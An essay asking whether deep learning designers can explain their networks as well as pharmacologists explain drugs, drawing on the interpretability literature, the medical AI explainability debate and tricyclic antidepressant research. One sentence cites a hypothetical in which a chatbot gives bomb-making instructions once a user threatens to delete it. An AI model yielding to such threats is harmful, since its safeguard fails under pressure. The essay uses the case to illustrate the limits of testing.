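# Can the designers of a deep learning system explain its behaviour as well as pharmacologists explain a drug's?

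## What is being asked, and what would count as a good hypothesis

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind most current systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers build a network of simple numerical units, train it on many examples, and keep the result if it performs well, instead of writing the rules themselves. The network often performs very well, but the people who built it still cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another.

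Doctors have long prescribed many drugs, psychiatric drugs in particular, without anyone fully understanding how they work. Matt Scherer (2017) compared deep learning systems to such drugs in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, an op-ed for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. Pharmacologists, he wrote, have hypotheses about why tricyclic antidepressants, an older family of drugs, seem to help people with depression and also people with nerve pain. The designers of a deep learning system can presumably form hypotheses too, about "how the system reached its current state", though theirs may be less well-informed.

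Scherer was arguing that when we don't know how a thing works, regulators should test it hard before sale, as the United States does with drugs, rather than ban it. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in the 1790s, when the leading theory was that bad-smelling fumes caused contagion and the discovery of viruses was nearly a century away. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar point with aspirin, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) recounts. Scherer's remark about designers comes in passing, with a "presumably" and no evidence. Half of it is also nearly empty, since anybody can form a hypothesis about anything. The questions that matter are whether the designers' hypotheses are any good and whether they really are worse than the pharmacologists'.

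### What the designers know

A deep learning system, or network, consists of many layers of units, often called neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard description. Each unit takes numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is

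a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where σ is the threshold-like function, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The first layer works on the data themselves, say the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer delivers the answer. The numbers that the units produce in between are the network's activations. Activations change with every new input. The weights stay put once training has ended, and together with the constants and the layout of the units they determine everything that the network computes.

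Before training, the weights are random numbers. The engineers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one. The training procedure then works through the examples and nudges every weight in whichever direction reduces the loss:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ)

The learning rate, ε, sets the size of the nudge. After many such steps, the engineers test the network on examples they held back and accept it if it does well. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes of its own role in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

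The designers can inspect both the training procedure and the finished network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to write the central step of the training procedure themselves. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls the finished network fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone who has the weights can look at each of them and recompute any output.

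The designers do not know how to interpret the numbers in the network. Duede contrasts this with ordinary linear regression. In a formula that predicts blood pressure from age and body weight, the number attached to age gives the change in blood pressure for each extra year. In a network, the number that links the 4,012th unit of one layer to the 977th unit of the next corresponds to nothing that anyone has named. The activations don't help much at first sight either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that neurons switch on in patterns that match no human concept. A designer who wants to know why a network classified a mole as malignant can print out the whole calculation correctly, but the printout will not explain the classification.

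This problem has persisted as the systems have improved. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often hard to predict, "even for developers".

### Two questions in one

Asking why a deep learning system did something can mean asking why training produced a network that behaves this way, or how the trained network gets from a given input to its output. Anders Søgaard, who writes on the philosophy of machine learning, has named the kind of ignorance that corresponds to each question, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies his terms to medicine. A network has training opacity when experts cannot tell by inspecting it how its weights resulted from its training data, and inference opacity when they cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives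 a certain output for a certain input.

Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to the network's size, because a person cannot hold millions of weights in mind. They attribute training opacity to sensitivity, because small changes in the training data, or just in the order of the examples, can alter the resulting network.

Stein and Raidl examine training more closely. They compare it with natural processes that magnify small differences, such as the change in a population from one generation to the next, which biologists model with a simple equation. Starting the equation at 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, while starting at 0.52 gives about 0.996. Training can be similarly sensitive. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully from one recipe for the random starting weights but failed to train at all from another that differed in a single parameter. The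 adjustment to each weight also depends on the current values of all the others and changes the adjustments they receive next, so a designer could not explain one weight's history separately. Stein and Raidl grant that designers who have the code, settings and data have a complete representation of the learning process. Such designers still find it very hard to predict even the rough character of what the process will do before running it.

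A system can have one of the two kinds of opacity without the other. A network with only two weights would be easy to follow by hand, but nobody could say which of a million training examples had moved either weight to its final value.

Scherer's sentence combines two questions, how training produced a system and how the finished system works. The phrase about how a system "reached its current state" concerns training. But Scherer compares the designers' hypotheses with those of pharmacologists, which concern what a finished drug does inside a patient. The counterpart of that is what a finished network does with an input. The closest equivalent of training is a drug's manufacture, and there chemists have little left to guess because they know the molecule's structure down to the atom. So it is fairer to compare the mechanisms of drugs with the workings of finished networks. The training question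 still matters because a designer who wants to prevent a behaviour next time needs to know where it came from.

### What a drug hypothesis consists of

A drug's mechanism of action is how it produces its effect in the body. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *mechanism of action* gives as examples an effect on an enzyme or on the growth of a cell. A full hypothesis about the mechanism has three parts: the target, which is the molecule (usually a protein) the drug is thought to act through; the chain of events that follows when the drug reaches the target; and the resulting effect in the patient.

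The 2025 US label for amitriptyline, a tricyclic, shows all of these on one page. The FDA's *Amitriptyline Hydrochloride Tablets, USP* first states that the drug's mechanism of action in man "is not known", a sentence also found on the 2003 label of the branded version, *Elavil PI*. It then gives a hypothesis. Amitriptyline blocks a pump in the membrane of nerve cells that takes two chemical messengers, norepinephrine and serotonin, back into the cell after use. With the pump blocked, the messengers may act for longer, and this is "believed by some" to relieve the depression. The wording weakens with each step. The label presents the action on the pump as fact, the prolonged nerve activity as something that "may" happen, and the effect on mood as something some people believe.

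A doctor cannot learn from any of this whether the tablets work. To find out, researchers run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a comparison such as a placebo, so that they can credit a difference in outcome to the drug. A trial can succeed while the mechanism remains a guess, and American law allows for that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, which covers older drugs, a manufacturer must generally support every listed use with adequate and well-controlled studies. If nobody knows the mode of action, the manufacturer need only say so on the label.

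A hypothesis about how a network computes an output has the same parts as a hypothesis about how a drug works. Some part of the network corresponds to the drug's target, a series of calculations corresponds to the events in the body, and the output corresponds to the effect. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings, often propose features or circuits. A feature is a pattern of activations that they take to represent one concept, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that they believe carries out one task.

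### Five standards

A complete hypothesis can still be only a plausible story. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about the inside of networks to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a proposed mechanism in any science should lead to observations beyond those used to build it, and that when several mechanisms fit, researchers should design interventions to tell them apart. Together, these demands give five standards that apply equally to drugs and networks: the hypothesis is specific enough to be wrong, it survives an intervention, it beats its rivals, it predicts new cases, and independent teams reach it. A hypothesis may meet some of these standards and fail others.

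A hypothesis has to rule something out to be specific enough to be wrong. *Position* (2026) proposes that every published claim about a mechanism should include at least one explicit falsifier, such as an intervention or a new measurement that would refute it. The amitriptyline hypothesis names a pump, so a drug that blocked the same pump just as well but did nothing for depression would count against it. Some explanations of networks fall well short of this standard. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which popular explanation methods produced reassuring accounts even of untrained systems, and an account that would look equally good for random weights rules nothing out. The early work on circuits set a better example. A forum post on *Zoom In* points out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if someone edits the weights.

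Editing a network's weights is already an intervention, because the researcher changes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect changes as the hypothesis requires. Giving a drug to patients does not test its supposed target in this way, because the drug may act on many molecules at once. The researcher has to interfere with the target, for instance by giving the drug to animals that lack it. If the drug works as well as ever, it must act by another route. With a network, the researcher can zero a part (an ablation) and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is easier than anything a pharmacologist can do to a patient, but the result has to be interpreted carefully. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that an ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. They add that other parts sometimes compensate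 for the loss, so the measured effect of removing a part can be too small.

Rival hypotheses are a problem in both fields. A drug can bind molecules its makers never meant it to bind, as the National Cancer Institute's entry *off-target effect* describes. A hypothesis that attributes the drug's effect to its intended target therefore has to explain the evidence better than one that attributes the effect to another molecule the drug binds.

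Lee and colleagues imagine a network that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine *El doctor*. One neuron switches on whenever this happens. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, then "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit every example equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the network is deriving gender from profession, which is a bias. If it detects men, it may only be expressing a gender that the sentence supplied. More examples of the same sort can't show which explanation is right, but sentences about women doctors, or about men who are not doctors, could. The problem also arises in real research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after the researchers had kept only those that matched the network's behaviour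 and had no unnecessary parts.

A mechanism is useful when it helps predict new cases. According to the National Cancer Institute, knowing how a drug acts may help doctors find the right dose and identify the patients most likely to respond. A claim about a network should likewise hold for inputs unlike those that suggested it. Lee and colleagues report that researchers found a feature tied to a chatbot's refusals by studying text in chat format, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text.

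Independent teams can agree more easily on a drug's effects than on its mechanism. To assess whether antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thinking in adults, the amitriptyline label draws on 295 short-term trials of 11 drugs, with over 77,000 patients. A claim about a drug's target needs similar support from separate laboratories that identify the same molecule, preferably by different methods.

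For networks, a claim about the procedure a circuit carries out may hold in the next network even when a claim about its particular components does not. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the procedure stayed much the same across training and across networks of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over pharmacologists, because two teams can study the same network, identical to the last weight, which no two laboratories can do with a patient. If the teams then disagree about how the network works, the difference must lie in their methods or in the inputs they chose.

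## The philosophical arguments that networks and drugs are alike or unlike

Like Scherer, philosophers and doctors have compared networks with drugs. They have argued about the comparison for years, mostly in relation to medical software that reads scans or recommends treatments. Most of them are responding to an argument that the philosopher Alex John London published in 2019.

### London's case for testing over explaining

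London starts with why people want explanations from experts. A structural engineer designing a bridge knows which properties of the site and materials matter, can calculate the stresses to within a useful margin, and can tell the town council why the arch has its shape. A network compares badly with this engineer because its designers did not give it a theory of its subject matter. It learns regularities in data that may or may not reflect the real causes.

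London replies that doctors are not much like bridge engineers either. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot say why lithium steadies mood. Much of medicine is therefore "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", as networks are. In such cases, decisions rest on an observed link between a treatment and a good result, with no theory of the underlying causes, and nobody can trace the steps in between. London finds the same traits in individual doctors. Patients in a clinic often differ from the people in trials, so a doctor has to judge how age or a second illness might change a drug's effect, and an equally qualified colleague might judge differently.

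London then argues that careful trials have often been a better guide than the theories that prompted them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Another theory, about how drugs act on tumours, led doctors to give patients with late-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. This treatment also harmed patients, and a central causal claim of the theory behind it was wrong too.

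London concludes that validation should come before explanation when little is known about causes. On this view, regulators should approve a network for a specific task, much as a drug's label lists its uses. Before approval, developers should test the network on varied data and then against the current standard of care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means accepting some missed diagnoses.

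The breast cancer cases show that respectable hypotheses about treatments can fail, but also that those hypotheses were definite enough to be shown wrong. London does not ask whether designers' hypotheses about networks are as definite.

London also doubts that explanations do what people want them to do. A common example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked those with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model in which they could correct the weight on asthma. London answers that the original model was right about deaths under current practice, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who needed care most. In this case, at least, people could explain a model's odd behaviour convincingly, because they knew how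 hospitals treated asthma and could infer what the training data must contain.

### Answers first, explanations later

Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, asked several researchers whether deep learning would ever be interpretable and whether it needed to be. Kyunghyun Cho, who was also working on antibody design at the biotechnology company Genentech, gave a short version of London's argument. He said that nobody knows the exact mechanism of most drugs, but that randomised trials for a carefully defined condition and population make up for this. He suggested that people could approve networks in the same way.

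Cho then added that knowing a drug's mechanism helps researchers guess which other patients and conditions it will suit, so they need fewer trials and meet fewer surprises. London plays this down. On Cho's view, a network can be useful without an explanation, but each new use needs its own evidence.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before they have the explanation. The label of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, gives its mechanism as unknown, as amitriptyline's does, and Zittrain thinks machine learning follows the same pattern in many more fields. The debt is often worth taking on, since a drug can save lives before anyone has a theory of how it works. But the risk grows with the number of unexplained things in use, because they interact. A hundred drugs make 4,950 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations,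 and doctors who don't know the mechanisms tend to discover which pairs are dangerous from the effects on patients. Zittrain expects the same trouble where one network's output becomes another's input. People who have a theory also get a warning when it stops working.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates what testing alone leaves out. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot will give bomb-making instructions if the user threatens to delete it. The tester knows that the safeguard fails, but not why, which part of the network is responsible or how to repair it. A failed drug trial leaves a pharmacologist in much the same position. London's programme helps determine when to withhold a product, but is less useful for making a better one.

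### Whether anyone needs an explanation

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, thinks the comparison between networks and lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works but does know that this patient is getting it because of unstable moods. The doctor can also look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. A doctor who passes on a network's recommendation may have only a probability of success. Even if the network had the patient's age, sex and history, nobody could say which of these weighed heavily in the recommendation. Chan believes patients are owed such reasons, both out of respect for their dignity and because people who understand a treatment are more likely to stick to it.

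Chan allows two exceptions. The first is for patients so ill that they have little to lose. The second is for a network used as a "co-pilot", which, like a spellchecker, suggests something the doctor had missed and the doctor then confirms independently.

London compares the network to a pill that works for unknown reasons, whereas Chan's reply compares it to the prescriber, who ought to have reasons. Both comparisons are fair for software that recommends treatments, but only London's concerns mechanisms. Chan's does not show that drugs' mechanisms are better understood than networks', since nobody can say how lithium steadies mood or how the network reached its recommendation.

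Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reply to Chan that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the network's training data, just as they can with the people in a lithium trial. This answers part of the objection. The comparison shows whether the network was trained on similar patients, but not what it learned from them.

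In the same review, Blackman and Veerapen collected 34 publications, from six years and 25 journals, that argued for or against the need for explanations in medical AI, and found neither a consensus nor a trend. London had become the figurehead of those who argued against the need. The philosopher Luciano Floridi led the other side, having proposed that explicability join the four traditional principles of medical ethics. The dispute has continued since, and *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) treats interpretability as equal in importance to accuracy and recommends models that people can follow from the start over opaque ones with explanations added afterwards.

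Nearly all of these arguments concern whether doctors, patients or regulators need an explanation, and few address whether the available explanations are true. Neither London's case for trials nor Chan's case for giving patients reasons depends on how well designers understand their networks. The few remarks about the quality of explanations are discouraging. Blackman and Veerapen note that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and they cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell a network's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones. Zachary Lipton, another of the researchers whom Goldblum and colleagues questioned, said that studies of whether explanations help people in real settings had overwhelmingly negative results. He also thought companies often use explanation methods to placate customers.

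### Whether a drug stays the same while a network changes

Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, gives a different reason for rejecting the comparison. A drug's mechanism is constant, and if it affects two people differently, that is because they are different organisms. Some medical AI systems keep adjusting to new data after regulators have approved them, so the system in use today may not work like the one that passed the tests. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop about AI in medicine, also contrasts the stable composition of a drug with systems that change over time and depend on their setting.

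The objection is a good one against networks that keep learning in use, but it is much weaker against a network whose weights stay fixed after training, which Stier calls a locked system and treats separately. Apart from any randomness that its operators add on purpose, a locked network will do exactly the same calculation on the same input next year, whereas a patient's body changes over time.

Stier also worries that locked systems may draw on databases that keep changing, and that a fixed algorithm may not handle a new kind of data as it handled the old. But a similar problem arises with drugs, since an input is to a network roughly what a patient is to a drug. Doctors do not expect a drug to have its usual effect in a patient with a failing liver, even though the molecule is unchanged. The difference is that human bodies vary within limits, while a network that accepts any text can receive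 almost anything.

Stier also points out that a treatment's success in a population of patients is not evidence that it will succeed in a particular patient who has never had it before. The same is true of a tablet. Stier argues that this gap matters little when people understand the mechanism, even approximately, but becomes serious when they know nothing about it. The quality of the hypothesis about the mechanism is therefore what matters for both drugs and networks.

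Pharmacologists do have one advantage, which is that a drug stays the same. Amitriptyline is the molecule it was decades ago, so each new finding about it adds to the old ones. A hypothesis about a network concerns one set of weights, and when the company retrains the network, somebody has to check whether the hypothesis still holds. Designers can keep studying the old version, but by then their customers may be using another.

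### What the analogy is for

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, accept London's comparison but think people have misread what it can do. People use some analogies to make predictions, as the philosopher Thomas Reid did in 1785 when he reasoned that since other planets resemble the earth in several ways, they may also be home to living things. The same kind of reasoning would conclude that trials suit networks because they suit drugs, and both are atheoretic, associationist and opaque. Ratti and Zuchowski object that even for drugs, these three traits do not imply that trials are suitable. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials can manage the risks of drugs.

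Other analogies suggest a method. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, in which a text in four letters had to be translated into a text in twenty. This gave biologists a way to look for the answer. Ratti and Zuchowski call such analogies generative and count London's among them. Generative analogies can also fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin championed the idea that atoms were vortices, but the methods for studying vortices were no use for investigating the structure inside an atom.

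The method they want to carry over comes from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who hold that a molecule becomes a treatment only with information about how to use it: the dose and timing, the patients it suits, and the outcome to expect over a given period. They call this information an intervention ensemble. Trials vary its parts to find where the drug works best and where it stops working. A good ensemble shows that the drug works under the conditions of the trials and lets a doctor judge whether a new patient falls within them.

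Ratti and Zuchowski's counterpart for networks is the learning ensemble, which has three parts:

- the conditions under which developers built the network, including its intended users, its hardware and the sources of its data
- its performance, with reasons for the choice of measures and separate results for subgroups of patients
- its function, meaning both what it does (sorting patients by risk, for instance) and the purpose that this is supposed to serve

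On this account, the fault in the pneumonia case was in the third part. The model sorted patients correctly, but its sorting could not be used to decide who needed care first.

Their most telling example is a system that seemed to recognise 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with an accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent. Its developers had classed 7.2 per cent of the raw genetic sequences from human cancers as non-human and matched them to microbes. A later study overturned the result. Cancer genomes are heavily mutated, so human sequences can look foreign, and databases of microbial genomes contain many mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes that the system relied on had never been found in humans. Critics could tell that something was wrong from their knowledge of the data and of biology, without access to the system's inner workings.

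A learning ensemble could therefore be complete without any hypothesis about how the network works. Ratti and Zuchowski do include explanation tools in the ensemble, but only to detect faults. A tool may reveal that a network relies on irrelevant parts of an image, but it cannot show that the network is sound.

In a footnote, they suggest that a drug's mechanism of action may involve millions of entities and activities, so it is not unreasonable to compare its complexity with a network's. No person is likely to understand it fully from a sketch. This is fair as a description of everything that happens after a patient swallows a tablet, but pharmacologists do not try to describe everything. The amitriptyline hypothesis includes only one pump and two chemical messengers. Size alone therefore does not make good hypotheses impossible in either field, and it matters more whether a short description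 can capture the important parts.

### The argument from access

Designers have a kind of evidence that pharmacologists lack. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed its advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah can record the response of every unit in a network to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same units the next day. Neuroscientists have worked hard to map which cells in a brain connect, but such a map would still not give them the strength of each connection. In a network, researchers can read every weight. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, have about a thousand distinct units, few enough for researchers to study one by one. Since every team can study the same network, Olah and colleagues all know a certain unit in it as a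 car detector and can build on one another's findings.

Olah was writing about brains, but much of the list also applies to drugs. A pharmacologist cannot go back in time and give a patient a placebo instead of the drug, so trials have to compare groups of people. A designer can run the same network twice on the same input and change only one thing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives this as a reason for optimism, because researchers can run any such experiment quickly, cheaply and with full access to the network. It still estimates that fully explaining a network would take about as much effort as fully explaining a biological one.

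Others have drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same access. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that complete knowledge of such networks and their training had not brought understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) described much the same situation.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people understand a thing only when they can describe it compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Researchers also could not readily shrink networks trained to label photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording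 attribute this to the many particular facts in the world that networks learn from. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, which nobody could work out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand the code that trains a network far better than the resulting network. Their reasoning favours the training half of Scherer's question, although Stein and Raidl's work on sensitivity shows how little a designer can predict from the training recipe alone.

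If Lillicrap and Kording are right, no amount of access will yield a short and complete account of a large network, though drug hypotheses are not complete accounts either. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a satisfying description is not guaranteed, but that some description shorter than a list of all the weights should exist, and that researchers can trust it if further experiments support it. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the researchers in the 2023 survey, expected that parts of networks would prove interpretable but that nobody would ever write by hand a program close to the best networks. If an explanation of one part of a network survived testing, it would be roughly equivalent to knowing a drug's target.

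Pharmacologists know a drug's structure and can learn from established physiology which organs and enzymes it will meet. They can expect the next patient to have the same ones, because people inherit a common body plan. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that conventional networks lack true inheritance and the constraints of biological development. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that limits on a network's size and weights may partly make up for this by pushing it towards recurring designs that researchers can learn to recognise.

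Lillicrap and Kording contrast the brain with a gas. A physicist can sum up a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but brain cells are not, since each may carry a history that goes back to birth. The pump that amitriptyline blocks is more like the atoms, because it is the same kind of protein from one nerve cell to the next and chemists can study it in isolation. The settled science does not extend to the step from the pump to mood, which depends on the whole brain and is the weakest part of the hypothesis. Network designers seldom have even a known part like the pump to start from. They have to discover what the parts of a network are before they can say what any part does.

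## How drug hypotheses are tested and how often they hold

Pharmacologists identify the part of the body a drug acts on, such as the pump that amitriptyline blocks, and connect it with an effect in patients through a series of tests that begins in a dish of cells and ends with people. No single test is enough, because each rules out only some rival explanations. A disputed hypothesis about antidepressants shows how the series works. Casarotto, Girych and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Antidepressant drugs act by directly binding to TRKB neurotrophin receptors* that antidepressants of every kind act by attaching to TrkB, a receptor on nerve cells. A receptor is a protein that passes a signal into the cell when the right molecule binds to it. For TrkB that molecule is BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells form and strengthen connections.

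### From a dish of cells to patients

Casarotto and colleagues had to show that the drugs bind to TrkB. They attached a chemical tag to fluoxetine (sold as Prozac) and measured how much of it bound to the receptor. It bound to TrkB but not to TrkA, a closely related receptor. Untagged fluoxetine displaced the tagged drug, so the two were competing for the same site. When the researchers replaced the stretch of TrkB that crosses the cell membrane with the matching stretch of TrkA, the drug no longer bound, so the site had to be in the part they replaced.

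A drug can bind its target in a dish and still fill too little of it in a patient. Drug molecules keep attaching to the target and falling off again. They attach faster when there is more drug and more free target, and they fall off faster when more of the target is occupied. Setting the two rates equal gives the fraction of the target that carries a drug molecule:

occupancy = drug concentration / (drug concentration + Kd)

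The dissociation constant, Kd, measures how loosely a drug binds to its target, so a smaller Kd means tighter binding. When the concentration equals Kd, the drug occupies 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, of the target sites. Occupying 90 per cent takes nine times that concentration, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9.

Casarotto and colleagues measured a Kd of 2.42 micromolar (millionths of a mole per litre) for fluoxetine and TrkB. They argue that this matches the levels that antidepressants reach in the brain during long treatment. The formula gives an occupancy of 29 per cent at 1 micromolar and about 80 per cent at 10 micromolar, the concentration used in several of their cell experiments. Fluoxetine binds the serotonin pump much more tightly. If its Kd there were, for illustration, a hundred times smaller, 1 micromolar would fill 98 per cent of the pumps. A low dose could therefore fill most of the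 pumps but hardly any of the TrkB, and whether patients recovered on it would help distinguish the two hypotheses.

The effect should also grow with the dose and level off as the drug occupies more of its target. Pharmacologists often summarise this curve by the ED50, the dose that gives half of the maximum effect. *Treatment of neuropathic pain in diabetic rats*, from September 2026, tested a combination of the tricyclic nortriptyline and the painkiller tramadol. If their effects had simply added up, the mixture would have had an ED50 of 4.1 milligrams per kilogram. The measured ED50 was 0.97, less than a quarter of that. The study attributes the difference to the two drugs acting through different mechanisms, but a dose curve does not identify the molecules involved.

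Animals that lack a drug's proposed target can help to show whether the drug works through it, though losing a whole protein may also disturb the animal in other ways. Casarotto and colleagues instead changed a single amino acid in TrkB, at position 433. Fluoxetine and the tricyclic imipramine no longer bound, while BDNF bound as tightly as before. *BDNF receptor TrkB as the mediator of the antidepressant drug action*, a 2022 review by the same group, reports that mice with one altered copy of the gene behave normally but do not respond to antidepressants.

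Even so, the change did more than remove the drug's binding site. It also made BDNF worse at pairing TrkB molecules and at triggering one of the signals inside the cell. Earlier work had shown that antidepressants need TrkB signalling to affect rodents' behaviour, even if they reach it indirectly. The drugs might therefore have failed in these mice because the receptor was weakened, even if they never bind to it directly.

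Researchers can also check a hypothesis with a second drug that acts on the same target, because two unrelated molecules are unlikely to share the same side targets. Casarotto and colleagues found that ketamine, which works much faster than ordinary antidepressants, also binds TrkB, and they count this in favour of a common mechanism. *Neurotrophin signalling in the human nervous system* calls the shared binding surprising, because nobody had developed any of these drugs to act on TrkB and some have unrelated structures.

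Human genetics provides evidence that laboratory experiments cannot. Some people are born with a variant that makes a gene more or less active. If they also get a disease more or less often, the gene probably plays a part in causing it, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein is more likely to work. The evidence is clearest for Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene. For common diseases, researchers use genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of very many people. These studies usually find many variants with small effects, and it is often uncertain which gene a variant affects.

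Trials in people come last. Phase I mainly checks safety and how the body handles the drug, Phase II looks for a benefit in patients, and Phase III confirms it in larger groups. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the hypothesis about the target.

### Why tricyclics relieve both depression and nerve pain

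Researchers knew that tricyclics relieved depression before they looked for the drugs' target. In the 1950s the Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn was trying imipramine, a tricyclic, on patients with schizophrenia when he noticed that it lifted depression. Researchers also had to explain why the same drugs ease neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves. Scherer picked a hard case, because a good hypothesis has to explain both effects.

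The leading hypothesis about pain relief is that it begins with blocking the pump that removes norepinephrine. Nerve fibres running from the brainstem to the spinal cord release norepinephrine there, which damps pain signals on their way to the brain. Blocking the pump leaves more norepinephrine in place. *Analgesic Mechanisms of Antidepressants for Neuropathic Pain* (Obata, 2017) reviews animal studies in which the extra norepinephrine acted on α2-adrenoceptors, one type of norepinephrine receptor, and also improved the function of the descending fibres, which nerve damage had impaired.

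Experiments on mice without particular receptors fit the idea that tricyclic antidepressants relieve pain by raising norepinephrine, but they point to different receptors for the next step. *Monoamines as Drug Targets in Chronic Pain* reports that amitriptyline lost its effect on pain in mice without α2-adrenoceptors. Nortriptyline and desipramine, two other tricyclics, failed to relieve nerve pain in mice without β2-adrenoceptors. This difference is odd because the body turns part of every dose of amitriptyline into nortriptyline. Some of the disagreement may come from researchers using different pain tests, from brief heat to lasting nerve damage.

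According to the 2024 review *Neuropathic pain, antidepressant drugs, and inflammation*, the antidepressant nortriptyline reduces inflammation indirectly, through norepinephrine in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. In this account, norepinephrine acts on β2 receptors on support cells around the nerve cells. The support cells then produce less TNF-α, a protein that drives inflammation and contributes to the pain.

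Researchers have also tested a second drug on the same target, formoterol, which doctors prescribe for chronic lung disease. It stimulates β2-adrenoceptors directly and so does not need the pump. *Peripheral Delta Opioid Receptors Mediate Formoterol Anti-allodynic Effect in a Mouse Model* cites several studies in which drugs of this class relieved nerve pain in mice. It also cites a study of chest surgery in which patients who inhaled such drugs around the time of the operation had a fivefold lower risk of lasting nerve pain. The human finding is an association, so something else about those patients may explain it. The paper's own experiments trace formoterol's effect to delta opioid receptors outside the brain and spinal cord. Opioid receptors, which morphine-like drugs also act on, may therefore be involved at a later step in the same mechanism rather than being a competing explanation.

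Sodium channels are a more independent candidate for how tricyclics relieve pain. These are pores in nerve membranes that nerves need in order to fire, and tricyclics block them. *Transdermal and Topical Drug Administration in the Treatment of Pain* reports clinical studies in which creams containing the tricyclics doxepin or amitriptyline relieved pain from damaged peripheral nerves. A cream acts mainly where it is applied, which makes a route through the brain less likely. But the review describes sodium channels only as a possible theoretical basis for the effect. Tricyclics also block two kinds of receptor, so relief from a cream does not show which target matters. *Use of oral neuromodulators in chronic pelvic pain* (2025) still lists the pump, sodium channels and one of those receptors, the NMDA receptor, as mechanisms of pain relief.

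Some evidence from patients suggests that norepinephrine matters more than serotonin. *The Link between Depression and Chronic Pain* describes a trial in 47 people whose pain persisted after shingles. Fluoxetine, which acts mainly on the serotonin pump, reduced pain, but the review reports that desipramine and amitriptyline gave more meaningful relief. With 47 patients and three drugs, the trial offers only modest support.

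Obata notes that the drugs ease pain sooner than they lift mood, which suggests that they work in different ways in the two conditions. Both ways could still begin at the pump. In depression, however, the drugs raise levels of the messengers quickly but patients take longer to feel better. The pump alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and some slower process must come in between.

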